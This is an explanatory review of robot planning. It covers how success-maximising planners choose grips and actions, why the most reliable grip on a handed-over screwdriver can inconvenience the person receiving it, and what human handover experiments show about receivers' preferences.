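# When the action most likely to succeed is not the one the user wants: task success and user satisfaction in robot planning

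## What a robot plans when asked to hand over a screwdriver

Robot planning means choosing, before a robot moves, a sequence of actions that will carry out an instruction. The robots discussed here are embodied agents, which are AI systems that act through a body, such as a robot arm, in the physical world or a simulation of it. A common approach is to estimate how likely each candidate sequence is to succeed and choose the one with the highest estimate. That may be enough for a robot sorting parts in a work cell with no people in it. But when a robot hands something to a person, the sequence most likely to succeed can still serve that person badly.

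*Text2Interaction* (Thumm, Agia and colleagues, 2024), a Conference on Robot Learning paper, gives the example of a user who asks a robot arm to hand over a screwdriver and to make sure that the user can comfortably grab it. The robot has to pick up the screwdriver and hold it out, and can grip it in three places.

In the handle plan, the robot grips the screwdriver by its handle. This plan is the most likely to work because the handle gives the most secure hold, but the robot's fingers cover the part the person needs, and the person gets the metal end. In the rod plan, the robot grips the metal shaft. The shaft is harder to hold, so the plan is less likely to work, but when it does, the handle is free for the person to take. In the tip plan, the robot tries to grip the very end of the metal. This would also leave the handle free, but the robot will almost certainly fail to pick up the screwdriver.

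The robot's choice among these plans depends on how its planner scores them. A planner that maximises only success chooses the handle plan. One that adds the success and preference scores chooses the tip plan, because that plan's high preference score outweighs the near-certainty that the pick will fail. Thumm and colleagues multiply the two scores instead, so a zero on either rules a plan out, and their planner chooses the rod plan.

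Two of the plans are easy to confuse because the metal end causes trouble in both. Scoring only success produces the handle plan, in which the metal end points at the person, whereas the simple sum produces the tip plan, in which the robot grips the metal end. Maximising success would never lead the robot to grip the tip, because that grip is the least likely to hold.

In the handle plan, the robot picks up the screwdriver by the handle, holds it out and lets go without any malfunction, but the person is left holding the metal shaft. They then have to regrasp the tool, turning it round before they can drive a screw. The robot has performed an unpreferred action, one that completes the task in a way the user did not want.

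Part of the trouble is that the two parties to a handover have different goals. *Object Handovers* (2020), a review by Ortenzi, Cosgun and colleagues, calls them the giver and the receiver. The giver aims to present the object well, hold it stably and release it safely. The receiver aims to take hold of it, steady it and then, usually, do something with it. A firm grip on the handle helps the giver hold the screwdriver stably but doesn't help the receiver, who wants to use it.

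### Primitives, skills, states and plans

All three plans have the same two steps, picking up the screwdriver and handing it over. Pick and hand over are primitives, basic robot actions whose details remain open. In *STAP*, a method for stringing such actions together, Agia, Migimatsu and colleagues (2022) describe a pick primitive in which the robot moves its hand to a given position and orientation, closes the gripper on the object and lifts. The primitive does not specify what that position and orientation should be. For a screwdriver, choosing them includes choosing whether to grip the handle, the rod or the tip.

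A skill is a primitive with those details filled in, together with the controller that carries it out. Thumm and colleagues list four parts: the primitive; an "action", their word for the numbers that fix how to pick or where to place; the controller, which is the software that steers the arm along its path; and controller settings such as maximum speed and stiffness. Two robots can therefore run the same primitive with the same grip and still feel quite different to the person in front of them if one moves quickly and the other slowly.

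The planner also needs a description of the scene, called the state. In *Text2Motion* (Lin, Agia and colleagues, 2023), the state is a list of numbers that gives the position, orientation and size of every object. A separate perception system supplies the positions. Each skill changes the state, and the next skill starts from that new state.

A plan is a sequence of skills meant to fulfil an instruction, and the order matters because early choices limit later ones. Agia and colleagues give the example of a robot that must use an L-shaped hook to drag a block within reach. If it picks up the hook in the wrong place, it cannot reach the block, even though the pick itself succeeded. Similarly, once a robot has closed its gripper on a screwdriver's handle, it has determined what the person can grab, unless it puts the tool down and picks it up again. A planner that estimates success can detect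 a badly held hook in advance because a later skill will fail, but it cannot detect a badly held screwdriver this way because no skill fails.

That follows from what "success" means to a planner: the robot physically carried out the skill. Lin and colleagues spell out the tests that they used in training:

- A pick succeeds if the robot grasps the object.
- A place succeeds if the object rests stably where it should.
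- A pull succeeds if the object moves at least five centimetres towards the robot.

Bumping into another object always counts as failure. The test for a pick doesn't specify which part of the object the robot must grasp, so a grip that holds passes whether it is on the handle or the rod. The planner has reason to prefer one grip to the other only if it holds more often or makes a later skill easier.

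The robot learns from many trials of this kind to estimate Q, the probability that a skill will physically work from a given state. A plan works only if every skill in it works.

Some research groups have people judge success instead of using a geometric test. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) showed three people a video of the robot alongside the instruction, and counted the attempt as a success if two of them agreed that the robot had accomplished it. Human judges might notice an awkward grip, but these judges were asked whether the robot had carried out a short instruction such as "pick up the can", so they had little room to assess how it did so.

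### Working, and working as the user wants

The plan can therefore work without the robot doing things the way the user wants, and vice versa. The same is true of tasks other than handing over a screwdriver.

*LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for personalised robots, uses the instruction to put a mug on the table throughout. If the user likes the handle to face outward, a robot that sets the mug down safely with its handle to the wall has completed the task but missed the preference. A robot that turns the handle outward and keeps well clear of the table corner the user asked it to avoid, but then lets the mug topple to the floor, has followed the user's preferences but failed the task. In the screwdriver example, the handle plan is a mismatch of the first kind and the tip plan is, at least in theory, one of the second.

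Users presumably want a plan that works and respects their preferences. In the planning formulas, user satisfaction is the event that both conditions are met. In user studies, the term is used more loosely for what people report when a researcher asks them afterwards. A formula can assign a high chance of satisfaction to a handover that a real person finds unpleasant, if whoever wrote the formula misjudged what that person cares about.

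Some evaluations measure the two events separately. *AnyUser* (2026), a system that takes instructions for household robots partly as sketches, reports one rate for completed tasks and a stricter one for tasks completed while keeping closely to the user's drawing. A robot that mops the right patch of floor but strays a little from the sketched path counts toward only the first rate, and one that follows the drawing but doesn't finish counts toward neither. The difference between the rates is the share of attempts in which the robot completed the task but didn't follow the drawing closely.

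In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) note that evaluations of general-purpose robot models mostly report just one number, the task success rate, which is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. They showed 112 people online real results from such evaluations and asked what would help them decide whether to use the robot. 79 percent found the robot's own estimate of its success rate useful, and 84 percent found its success rate on similar tasks useful. Participants also wanted information that a success rate doesn't include. Eight wanted to know how fast the robot would be. In a smaller follow-up, where 14 people watched a real arm put soup cans on a shelf, one asked whether a failure would damage anything or hurt anyone, and another worried about a can landing on a ceramic tile floor.

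This evidence is indirect. The study was about deciding whether to trust a robot with a chore, and people asked mostly about the robot's abilities and failures, and little about how it does a job that goes well. Still, their questions about speed do concern how the robot does the job, and they asked them without being prompted to think about preferences.

A robot can also carry out every skill in its plan without doing what the instruction said. Lin and colleagues imagine a table with two dishes and the instruction to move all the dishes to the sink. A plan that moves only one dish may have an excellent chance of success at each skill, but it leaves the other dish on the table. They have a language model translate the instruction into a goal that software can check, so that the planner accepts only plans whose predicted outcome meets it. This rules out the one-dish plan, but it would not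 by itself make the robot hand over the screwdriver the way the user wants, because a goal such as "the user has the screwdriver" is met however the robot held it.

### Task, motion and control

Thumm and colleagues distinguish three levels at which people have preferences about a robot's behaviour. The dishes and screwdriver examples go wrong at different levels.

The task level covers what the robot should do. In the mug example, a user who likes to protect the table wants the robot to put the mug on a coaster, so the robot has to choose a different place for it. The motion level covers which grip or path the robot should use. The screwdriver example belongs here because the robot plans the right steps but uses the wrong grip. The control level covers how fast, softly or precisely the robot should move. Someone who wants a table wiped gently objects only to the pressure, not to the steps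 or the path.

Control preferences are the hardest of the three to put into words. In *TacStyle*, Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues (2026) point out that a request for "a bit more pressure than before" does not tell a robot how much force to apply, because pressure varies continuously and the labels people use for it are coarse. People also differ for good reasons. The researchers give the example of a robot that guides a patient's movements in physical rehabilitation, where some patients may want gentle help that leaves them in charge and others a firmer hold that feels more stable. The survey *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) notes more generally that a body adds physical force to whatever preference the robot is learning. A robot that uses the wrong grip strength can hurt someone.

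The boundaries between the levels are not sharp. Li and colleagues instead divide preferences into those about which object or place to choose (the coaster), those about how to perform a particular skill (the outward-facing handle), and those about the physical properties of the movement (a request to hurry up or to stay away from part of the table). Thumm and colleagues would split the last group, putting speed at the control level and the route at the motion level. The labels matter little. Li and colleagues insist that a preference constrains how the robot reaches a goal without changing the goal, and this applies to the coaster as much as to the speed.

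A single word from the user can also apply to more than one level of the robot's behaviour. Thumm and colleagues consider the instruction to put a vase on the desk carefully. The planner could apply "carefully" to the motion and favour placements in which the base of the vase comes down nearly flat on the desk. Or it could keep the same placement and switch to a slower, more yielding controller to set the vase down more softly. Both readings are reasonable, and the user has not said which one they mean.

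Choices on one level can loosen or tighten the requirements on another. Suppose the user says they do not want the screwdriver's tip to hit them. If the controller guarantees that the robot will stop fully before it can touch anyone, the tip can point towards the person for most of the movement without much harm, as long as the robot turns it away at the end. If the controller allows contact at low speed, the robot should keep the tip pointed away the whole time.

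The same primitive can matter to the user at one point in a plan and not at another. If the robot cannot reach the right orientation with a single pick, it may have to pick the screwdriver up, set it down differently and pick it up again before the handover. Thumm and colleagues observe that the user has no reason to care about the first grip, since the user never touches the tool while the robot holds it that way. The user may care a good deal about the second grip. A planner that scored every pick against the same preference would make the first grip less reliable without benefiting the user, so it has to take later steps into account when evaluating a grip.

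## How a planner finds the action most likely to succeed, and what it ignores

A planner that ranks the handle plan first does so because of the trials the robot learned from. Two systems from Stanford University show the full procedure. Agia and colleagues built STAP, and Lin and colleagues built Text2Motion on top of it. Both are a few years old, and according to Epoch AI, a research group, large pretrained models have since become the default for robot manipulation. The older planners are still worth studying because they compute success as an explicit number and later planners that account for preferences were developed from them.

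### Learning how likely a skill is to work

The robot first attempts each skill in simulation, from some starting state and with a chosen action. Each trial scores 1 if the skill worked and 0 if it didn't. Lin and colleagues ran a million trials with random actions for each of four skills (picking, placing, pulling and pushing). Random pulls and pushes worked only about 3 percent of the time, so the researchers adjusted the sampling to give the robot enough successes to learn from.

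A neural network, the Q-function, then learns to predict the label from the state and the action. Its output is a probability because the labels are ones and zeros, and their average is the share of ones. If a grip on a handle held in 95 trials out of 100, the average label is 0.95, and a good Q-function should output a value close to 0.95. More than 95 percent of the attempts that Lin and colleagues' networks classed as successes did succeed, and the networks correctly classed more than 95 percent of the successful attempts.

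A second network, the transition model, predicts the state after a skill is executed. It learns from the same trials by reducing the squared difference between the predicted and actual states. The planner needs these predictions because it has to estimate the chance that a handover will work before the robot has picked anything up, and that chance depends on how the robot will be holding the screwdriver.

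With both networks, the planner can score a whole plan. It computes Q for the first skill in the current state, predicts the next state, computes Q for the second skill there, and so on to the end. It then multiplies the Q-values to get the plan's score. If the pick has a Q of 0.95 and the handover a Q of 0.90, the plan scores 0.855. Multiplying assumes that whether a skill works depends only on the state it starts from and the action taken (the Markov assumption).

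Agia and colleagues explain why they multiply the Q-values rather than add them. If nine of a plan's ten skills are certain to work and one is certain to fail, the Q-values add up to 9. So do those of a second plan whose ten skills each have a Q of 0.9. Multiplying the Q-values gives each plan's chance of success, which is 0 for the first and about 35 percent for the second.

The product also lets a later skill influence an earlier action. In a two-dimensional demonstration, the robot must place a block on the ground and then push it under a receptacle. The placing skill succeeds if the block ends up on the ground, but from some positions something obstructs the push. The product is high only where both skills are likely to work, so the planner puts the block there.

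### Searching for the best action

In STAP, the action for each skill consists of four numbers. For a pick, three of them give the position of the gripper relative to the object and the fourth gives its rotation. A plan with four skills therefore has 16 numbers to choose, which is too many for the planner to try every combination. It uses the cross-entropy method, a search that works in rounds:

1. Sample many candidate sets of actions at random around a starting guess.
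2. Score each candidate by its product of Q-values.
3. Keep the few with the highest scores.
4. Centre the next round of sampling on those, and repeat.

The starting guess comes from a policy, a network that proposes a good action for one skill without considering the skills that follow. In Lin and colleagues' version, the planner runs ten rounds of 10,000 candidates each and uses the ten best from each round to centre the next. With a screwdriver, the search would move towards whichever part gives the most reliable grip.

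The method is good at maximising success. Agia and colleagues compared it with an "oracle" that ran candidate plans in the simulator to see which ones worked. Their planner nearly matched the oracle's success rate and ran about 10,000 times faster, though the comparison covered only two of the simpler tasks because the oracle was too slow for the rest. On a wider set of nine tasks, each needing between four and ten skills, the planner matched or beat a rival system on six, even though the rival had trained on those tasks. Poor search therefore does not explain the problem with the handle plan.

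### Which step to take, and how to take it

Users express their wishes in words, so a planner that uses a language model might seem able to take those wishes into account. SayCan, the kitchen-robot system that Ahn and colleagues described in 2022, was an early planner of this kind. When a user says they have spilled a drink, a language model on its own might suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is no use if there isn't one in the room or the robot can't operate it.

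SayCan gives each of the robot's skills two scores. The first is the language model's probability that the skill's description, such as "find a sponge", is a sensible next step for the instruction. The second is the probability that the robot's usual way of carrying out the skill will work from the current state. SayCan multiplies the two, and the robot performs the skill with the highest product. SayCan then adds that skill to the list of steps so far and scores all the skills again, stopping when "done" scores highest.

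The user's instruction affects only the first score, which is about what skill to use. Once SayCan has selected "pick up the screwdriver", the skill's policy decides where the gripper closes, and that policy receives the skill's short description, not the user's full request. The second score estimates whether the pick will work, not whether the user will like it.

Designers could let a planner choose some aspects of how an action is done by adding separate skills, such as "pick up the screwdriver by the shaft". This is practical for a few common requests. But Ahn and colleagues already proposed 551 skills for 17 objects, and adding a version of each for every grip and speed that someone might want would multiply that number many times over.

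Lin and colleagues had the planner choose the action as well as the skill. SayCan evaluates only the next skill, so it cannot detect an early mistake such as the badly held hook. In Text2Motion, a language model proposes whole sequences of skills, and STAP searches for the actions that make each sequence most likely to work. If none of the sequences reaches the goal, the planner builds the plan one skill at a time, still checking how the skills fit together. On tabletop tasks, Text2Motion succeeded 82 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for earlier language-based planners.

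Text2Motion chooses how to carry out a step without using the instruction. Lin and colleagues write the planner's objective as the product of two probabilities, that the sequence of skills satisfies the instruction and that the robot can carry it out. They note that the second is independent of the instruction, and it is the only one that the grip affects. If a user asks for the screwdriver "so that I can comfortably grab it", the request may change which skills are in the plan, but it won't change where the robot grips. The goal check won't change the grip either, because it describes the scene only by whether one object is on another, under another, or in the robot's hand.

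### What grasp planners learn from

Grasp planners, which choose a grip for a single object, learn in much the same way. In *Dex-Net 2.0*, Mahler, Liang and colleagues (2017) trained a network on 6.7 million computer-generated depth images, each paired with a possible two-finger grip on one of 1,500 model objects. They labeled a grip 1 if calculations showed it was robust and the gripper didn't collide with the object or the table. The network learned to estimate the probability of a 1, and the robot used the highest-scoring grip it could reach. In tests on a real robot, a grip counted as a success if the gripper still held the object after lifting, carrying and shaking it. On 40 household objects, the robot succeeded 94 percent of the time when it used the cross-entropy method to search for grips.

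Later datasets use physics simulators for the labels, but the tests are similar:

- In *ACRONYM* (2020), a grip succeeds if the object still touches both fingers after a simulated shake.
- *Get a Grip* (2024) covers hands with several fingers. At least three segments of the hand must touch the object, and the palm must not. While the hand lifts the object 20 centimetres, the object may shift by no more than 10 centimetres and turn by no more than 45 degrees.
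- Murali, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2025), in *GraspGen*, produced 53 million simulated grips, and labelled most of them by whether the gripper still had stable contact with the object after a shake.
- In *ARMFUL* (2026), where a robot wraps its whole arm around a large object, the object must rise 10 centimetres clear of the table and stay there for two seconds. A stricter version of the test then shakes and pushes it.

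These tests help to explain why a screwdriver's handle scores well. In Mahler and colleagues' calculations, a grip is robust if it should still hold when the object or gripper is slightly out of place or there is less friction than expected. A handle is broad, so fingers that close a few millimetres off target still land on it, as long as it fits between them. A thin shaft leaves less room for error and is also harder to see. Some of the most common failures in Mahler and colleagues' experiments happened because the depth camera missed thin parts of an object. They did not compare the two ends of a screwdriver, so this explanation is an inference from how the planner computes robustness.

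### What the success label leaves out

None of these tests involves a person who will take the object, so a tiny difference in reliability can settle the choice. Suppose a grip on the handle holds in 97 percent of trials and a grip on the shaft in 96 percent. The planner always chooses the handle, whether that grip would slightly inconvenience the receiver or point a blade at them, because the receiver's comfort isn't part of what it maximises.

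More training doesn't fix this. With ten times as many trials, the robot would estimate the 97 and the 96 more accurately and choose the handle more consistently.

How much this matters in practice depends on how often the firmest grip is also inconvenient. Many objects may present no conflict, but conflicts aren't rare. In one handover experiment, only 49 percent of a grasp planner's grips left free the part that the receiver needed.

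A designer can also restrict which grips the planner may consider. Mahler and colleagues kept the Q-function separate from the set of allowed grips so that users could add constraints for a particular task without retraining the network. A rule against gripping handles during handovers would remove the handle plan from the screwdriver example. But someone has to write such a rule for each kind of object, and under an absolute ban, a robot that can reach only the screwdriver's handle either can't pick it up or has to move it into a better position first.

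In 2022, Agia and colleagues recognized that success was not the only thing that mattered in planning, and left to future work objectives that capture properties of a robot's movements "beyond their geometric feasibility". The same sentence appears in Agia's 2026 doctoral dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*. The dissertation chapter largely reproduces the earlier paper, so the repetition doesn't show that nobody had made progress in between. Agia had by then co-written *Text2Interaction*, which does plan for preferences. But evaluations of general-purpose robot models still mostly report success alone. A vision-language-action model (VLA), a single neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements, could have the same gap if its developers train and select it on success alone.

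### When the lead in success isn't real

In some cases the user gives up comfort and the robot gains nothing, because Q-values are only estimates. Some are too high and others too low, and a planner that picks the highest one tends to pick an overestimate. Researchers call this the optimizer's curse, or maximisation bias. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that it follows from the inequality E[max X] ≥ max E[X], which means that the highest of several noisy scores is, on average, at least as high as the best option's average score.

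Suppose 100 grips each hold 90 percent of the time, and a Q-function's estimates are typically off by about three percentage points in either direction. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 100 estimates will average about 97 or 98 percent, but the robot will still drop the object one time in ten. Real errors are not independent, because a network that overestimates one grip probably overestimates the grips next to it, and this makes the highest estimate less inflated. But a search that scores 100,000 candidates has many chances to find an overestimate.

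Lin and colleagues describe a mild form of the problem. Their Q-functions may rate placing a dish on a rack before a cup as harder than the reverse, even though the two orders are geometrically equivalent. The planner then chooses one order because of an estimation error. Nobody minds which goes first, but if the same kind of error made the robot grasp a screwdriver by the handle instead of the shaft, the receiver would get the metal end with no gain in reliability.

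The errors can be much larger when the robot encounters something unlike its training data. Language models sometimes proposed impossible skills, such as picking up the table, and the Q-functions gave some of these high scores. Lin and colleagues trained eight Q-functions for each skill and rejected any step for which their scores differed too much. Agia and colleagues filtered out doubtful plans using a different measure of uncertainty. The filter raised the success rate substantially on a packing task with objects in unfamiliar positions, but lowered it slightly on a task with a hook. Murali and colleagues used the grips proposed by one network to train the network that ranks them, so that the ranking network learned to give low scores to grips that only look good.

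A model that is accurate on average can still mislead a planner. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a model is accurate and well calibrated on its data, yet all the benefit it predicts for the best-looking option is illusory. This happens because optimising leads to the options on which the model performs badly. *Regret Minimization with Noisy Observations* (2022) shows that always taking the highest estimate can be worse than the best possible rule by an arbitrarily large factor, even when the errors average out to zero. A better rule adjusts each estimate according to how noisy it is.

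Neither result is about robots, and both show what can happen rather than what usually happens. In the oracle comparison, STAP's predicted success was close to its actual success, so the bias is probably small on familiar tasks. It matters most when the best grips are almost equally likely to succeed, which is also when the planner could have chosen the more comfortable grip with almost the same chance of success.

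### Changing what counts as success

If the label is the problem, one solution is to change it. Valerio Ortenzi, who was first author on the handover review, and several colleagues proposed this in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. According to the University of Birmingham's account of their work, the usual standard counts a grasp as successful if the robot holds the object stably for an arbitrary length of time. The researchers argued that such a grasp may be a failure in the real world because the standard doesn't account for why the robot is picking the object up, according to Sant'Anna Magazine's *Robots Need a New Philosophy to Get a Grip* (2019).

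One of their examples is the screwdriver handed over blade first. Another is a factory robot that picks up a parcel securely and without damage but covers the barcode with its gripper, so the firm can no longer track the parcel. The researchers wanted the purpose of the grasp to determine whether it counts as a success.

The rest of the planner could stay as it is. If a trial scored 1 only when the robot held the screwdriver and the receiver could take it by the handle, grips on the handle would score 0 even when the robot kept hold of the screwdriver. Their Q-values would fall, and the same search would choose a grip on the shaft. This change would nearly solve the parcel case, because everyone who handles the parcel needs to see the barcode and a simulator can check whether the gripper covers it.

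The new label still has to specify whose purpose counts. Murali and colleagues mention gripping a mug by its handle in order to pour. That grip is sensible if the robot is going to pour, but poor if it is about to hand the mug to someone else. *IFG* (2025) describes a system for functional grasping, meaning grips that suit what an object is for. A vision-language model helps guide the grips, and the developers then test them in simulation and discard those that often fail. The remaining grips partly reflect the object's use, but they may not suit the next person to hold it.

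The labels are also harder to get. A simulator can check whether an object is still touching the gripper, but not whether a person would find the handover awkward. Researchers can substitute a geometric test, such as whether the handle is free and faces the receiver, or they can ask people. The geometric test takes little computation but depends on the designer's guess about what receivers want. Asking people reduces the guesswork, but having them rate a million handovers per skill is impractical.

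The proposal's biggest difficulty is that people want different things. One person wants the screwdriver's handle facing them so that they can start work. Another only plans to drop the screwdriver into a toolbox, and would rather the robot used its firmest grip and handed it over without delay. The same handover should get a 1 from the first person and a 0 from the second. If the robot learns from both without knowing which person it is serving, its Q-function will estimate the share of people who would be content. The planner will then choose what suits the majority, even when the robot is serving someone in the minority.

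Researchers could also give the network the user's instruction, or information about the user, as input. In principle this solves the problem, but the robot would then need trials that cover the range of users and requests. Training the networks for Lin and colleagues' four skills took about 12 hours, in addition to the simulated trials. That is acceptable if the robot trains once, but too slow when a user says "the other way round this time" and expects the next handover to be different.

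A combined label also hides why an attempt failed. Dropping a glass and offering it at an awkward angle both get a 0, although most people would much prefer the second. Thumm and colleagues avoid this by keeping the physical label and its Q-function unchanged and multiplying the Q-function's output by separate preference terms, which a language model writes for each new instruction.

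## What people want when they are handed a tool

A planner needs separate preference terms only if people care how a robot hands things to them. Researchers have tested this by having robots offer objects in different ways and by watching how people pass objects to each other. The robot experiments were small, with 10 to 22 participants each, but all found that the way the robot presents an object affects people's experience of a successful handover.

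### Poses that people choose and poses that a planner computes

*Human Preferences for Robot-Human Hand-over Configurations* (Cakmak, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2011) compared two ways of choosing how a household robot should hold out a plate, a notebook, a bottle, a shaker and a mug.

In the first, a planner used a computer model of a person 162 centimetres tall. It looked for the position and orientation of the object that would let the modelled person grasp it in the most ways, and then for a grip that left the robot's arm plenty of options. This planner took the receiver's reach into account, so it already did more for the receiver than one that maximises only the robot's own success.

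In the second, the robot learned from examples. Ten people used sliders on a screen to set up four good and four bad handovers for each object. The robot then chose the pose most similar to the good examples and least similar to the bad ones.

Ten participants then took each object from the real robot twice, once in each pose, and compared the two. They preferred the learned pose in 62 percent of the comparisons and found it more natural in 64 percent. They split almost evenly on which was easier to take, with 54 percent choosing the learned pose. The naturalness result was borderline statistically significant (p = .05), and the preference result was not significant (p = .09). The analysis also assumed that the 50 answers to each question were independent, although each person gave five of them, so the evidence is probably weaker than the p-values indicate.

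From the videos, the researchers counted how often people had to bend forward, step forward or stretch out an arm fully, and found 28 instances with the planned poses and 36 with the learned ones. The planner had made the objects somewhat easier to reach, as it was designed to do, but people still tended to prefer the learned poses. However, six of the ten preferred the planned pose for the notebook, and one participant said that she hadn't needed to stretch as far.

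The people who set up the examples largely agreed with each other about what a good handover looks like. They also chose between 61 pairs of pictures of handovers, and shared several preferences:

- They preferred the object in its everyday orientation, such as a bottle standing upright, in 84 percent of choices.
- They preferred it high rather than low (86 percent) and near rather than far (74 percent).
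- They preferred it on the left of the space in front of the receiver's right hand, which is closer to the middle of the receiver's view (90 percent).
- They preferred the robot's arm extended (92 percent) and in a posture that a human arm could also adopt (76 percent).

Some pairs differed in more than one way, so these preferences overlap. The last two are about how the robot looks, so a planner that accounts for just the object and the receiver's reach would satisfy them only by chance.

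However, people's choices on a screen are an imperfect guide to what suits them. Sixty percent of the shaker poses that participants had labelled good were out of the modelled person's reach. The model's short height may partly explain this, since the people who later took objects from the robot were about 13 centimetres taller on average. Participants were also judging a picture, without having to take anything.

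Participants in the experiment also put each object on a tray behind them instead of using it, so the researchers could not have detected whether a pose would force people to regrasp the object.

### What the firmest grip costs the receiver

In *The Grasp Strategy of a Robot Passer Influences Performance and Quality* (Ortenzi, Cini and colleagues, 2020), 22 people with little or no experience of robots took a screwdriver, a drill, a pair of scissors, a mug and a mustard bottle from a robot arm and used each for a task as quickly as they could. With the screwdriver, they had to turn a screw half a turn, put the tool down and press a button.

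The robot held each object in two ways, three times each. For the first, the researchers simulated 100 grips per object with an established grasp planner and took the most stable. They chose the second manually, so that the part the receiver needed was free and faced the right way. The two aims often conflicted. For every object except the bottle, more than 73 percent of the simulated grips covered at least some of the part a person would hold to use it.

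Everyone completed the tasks with both grips, so a success rate would have shown no difference between them. But people had to regrasp the object in 71 percent of trials with the stable grips and 21 percent with the task-oriented ones. To regrasp it, they shifted it within one hand or used the other hand to help. They also finished four of the five tasks faster when the robot used the task-oriented grip. The table gives the size of this effect as r, for which 0.1 is conventionally small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large.

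| Object | Problem with the most stable grip | Effect on task time (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Mustard bottle | Bottle turned the wrong way | 0.18 (not significant) |
| Screwdriver | Handle partly covered | 0.33 |
| Drill | Handle free but turned the wrong way | 0.35 |
| Mug | Handle covered | 0.46 |
| Scissors | Handles partly covered and turned the wrong way | 0.51 |

Most participants preferred the task-oriented grip for every object, including the bottle, where it saved no measurable time. For the other four objects, they also agreed more strongly that the robot had contributed to the team and paid attention to their goal.

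The screwdriver was one of the milder cases, and people used it without regrasping in more than half of the trials even with the stable grip. Ortenzi and colleagues explain that a screwdriver's handle is easy to grip and works at any rotation about its long axis, whereas scissors and mugs have holes that people must put their fingers through. But in this experiment the robot covered only part of the screwdriver's handle and pointed the tool the right way. The handle plan, which presents the metal end, would probably have caused more trouble.

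The researchers placed every object in the robot's hand, so the robot never had to pick anything up. The experiment therefore measured how much a considerate grip helps the receiver, but not how many more objects a robot would drop by using that grip.

The grip didn't change how long people took to reach for the object. The researchers suggest that people in a hurry take whatever hold is quickest and adjust their grip afterwards. If so, a robot that judged its handovers by how promptly people took the object would miss most of the inconvenience.

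### Seeing the handle

A later experiment found that the robot's grip does affect people's reach when they are choosing a grip for using the tool and aren't racing. In *Robot, Pass Me the Tool*, Ortenzi, Filipovica and colleagues (2022) had 17 people take a hammer, a screwdriver and a pair of scissors from a simulated robot arm in virtual reality. The robot held each tool in 40 different ways. The researchers asked participants to take each tool as if they were about to use it, and mixed in some timed trials in which they only had to be fast.

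The researchers measured how much of the handle a person could see. For each pose, they counted the handle's visible pixels from a fixed viewpoint in front of the robot and divided by the number visible in a pose that showed the handle clearly. They then sorted the poses into four levels, from under 40 percent visible to over 80 percent.

After each reach, participants rated how well they would be able to hold the tool and how easily they could use it straight away, on scales scored from 0 to 100. Each step up in visibility raised the rating for holding by about 9 points and the rating for ease of use by about 13. For the scissors, both ratings rose by only roughly 5 points. The researchers suspect that people often take scissors with a temporary grip anyway and then rearrange their fingers, so seeing the handles helps less.

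People were also slightly quicker when the handle was more visible. Each step up in visibility cut about 0.04 seconds from the time they took to start moving and 0.06 seconds from the reach itself, a total of about a third of a second between the lowest and highest levels. People also moved their heads less from side to side when they could see the handle well, presumably because they had less need to look round the robot's hand.

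The change in where people grasped the tool probably matters more than the time saved. They were more likely to grasp the handle at the second visibility level than at the first, and at the fourth than at the third, with no clear difference between the second and third. Ortenzi and colleagues therefore suggest that robots keep more than 80 percent of the handle visible, though they say this rule of thumb needs further testing. When the handle was largely hidden, some participants spoke to the robot in disbelief.

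Each trial ended when the person's hand touched the tool, so participants were predicting how well they could use it. The regrasps in the 2020 experiment suggest that these predictions are at least roughly right, since people who received objects with the handle covered or badly turned had more work to do.

### How people hand things to each other

People mostly spare each other this work. In *On the choice of grasp type and location*, Cini, Ortenzi and colleagues (2019) filmed 17 pairs of people with 17 objects, including a screwdriver and a key, and classified 5,202 grips. One person in each pair first used the objects alone and then handed them to the other. Each object had two tasks, one of which was to put it on a box and the other specific to the object.

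People working alone always held the screwdriver by its handle, whichever job they had. When they handed it to a partner, they held the handle 61 percent of the time if the partner only had to put it on the box, and 22 percent of the time if the partner had to use it. For the key, the figures were 84 percent and 6 percent. Only the receiver's next task differed in each comparison.

Givers also used their fingertips more, with these "precision" grips rising from 51 percent of grips when people worked alone to 74 percent in handovers. A fingertip grip covers less of the object and lets the giver feel when the receiver has taken hold, but it is generally less stable than a whole-hand grip. Givers therefore accepted a less secure hold because it suited the receiver.

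These numbers may overstate how considerate people are in everyday life. The researchers told participants to use one hand and to avoid shifting the object in it, so the receiver had few ways to correct a careless handover.

Psychologists had already found similar foresight in people handling objects on their own. *Choosing Actions* (Rosenbaum, Chapman and colleagues, 2013) traces the research to a waiter Rosenbaum saw filling glasses that had been standing upside down on a table. The waiter grasped each glass awkwardly, with his thumb pointing down, so that when he turned it over his thumb pointed up and he could pour comfortably.

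Rosenbaum's group reproduced this in the laboratory with a wooden rod, black at one end and white at the other, that lay on a stand. They asked students to pick it up with the right hand and stand a particular end on a target. The students took the rod with the palm down for the black end and with the palm up, which they found less comfortable, for the white end. Either way, they finished with the thumb up. People accept an awkward first grip in order to finish in a comfortable position, a tendency the researchers named the end-state comfort effect.

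In a later experiment, people turned a disk to a set position. Only half of them showed the effect when a bolt stopped the disk in the right place, but many more did when they had to stop it there themselves. Rosenbaum and colleagues conclude that people may care less about comfort than about having good control when they need it. This explanation fits the screwdriver well, since its user has to centre the tip on a screw.

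A person doing a whole task alone has an obvious reason to accept an awkward start if it leads to a comfortable finish. In a handover, the giver has the awkward start, but the receiver gets the comfortable finish. A robot that scores only its own pick and handover therefore counts the drawbacks of the worse grip but not the benefit to the receiver.

How much human givers sacrifice is less clear. Gonzalez, Studenka and colleagues (2011), in *Extending end-state comfort effect*, tested whether people would put up with an awkward posture so that a partner could start using a tool comfortably. The partner could start comfortably in every trial, and the givers found ways to allow this without giving up their own comfort at the end of the movement.

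The study had only ten participants, and Kopnarski, Rudisch and Voelcker-Rehage (2023), in *A systematic review of handover actions in human dyads*, rated its risk of bias as high. They rated the risk for Cini and colleagues' experiment as moderate. Their search, which ran to June 2021, found ten suitable studies of handovers between people. Three examined how givers choose their grip, and all three suggested that givers consider the receiver's comfort. The largest of these three, with 44 participants, had a low risk of bias.

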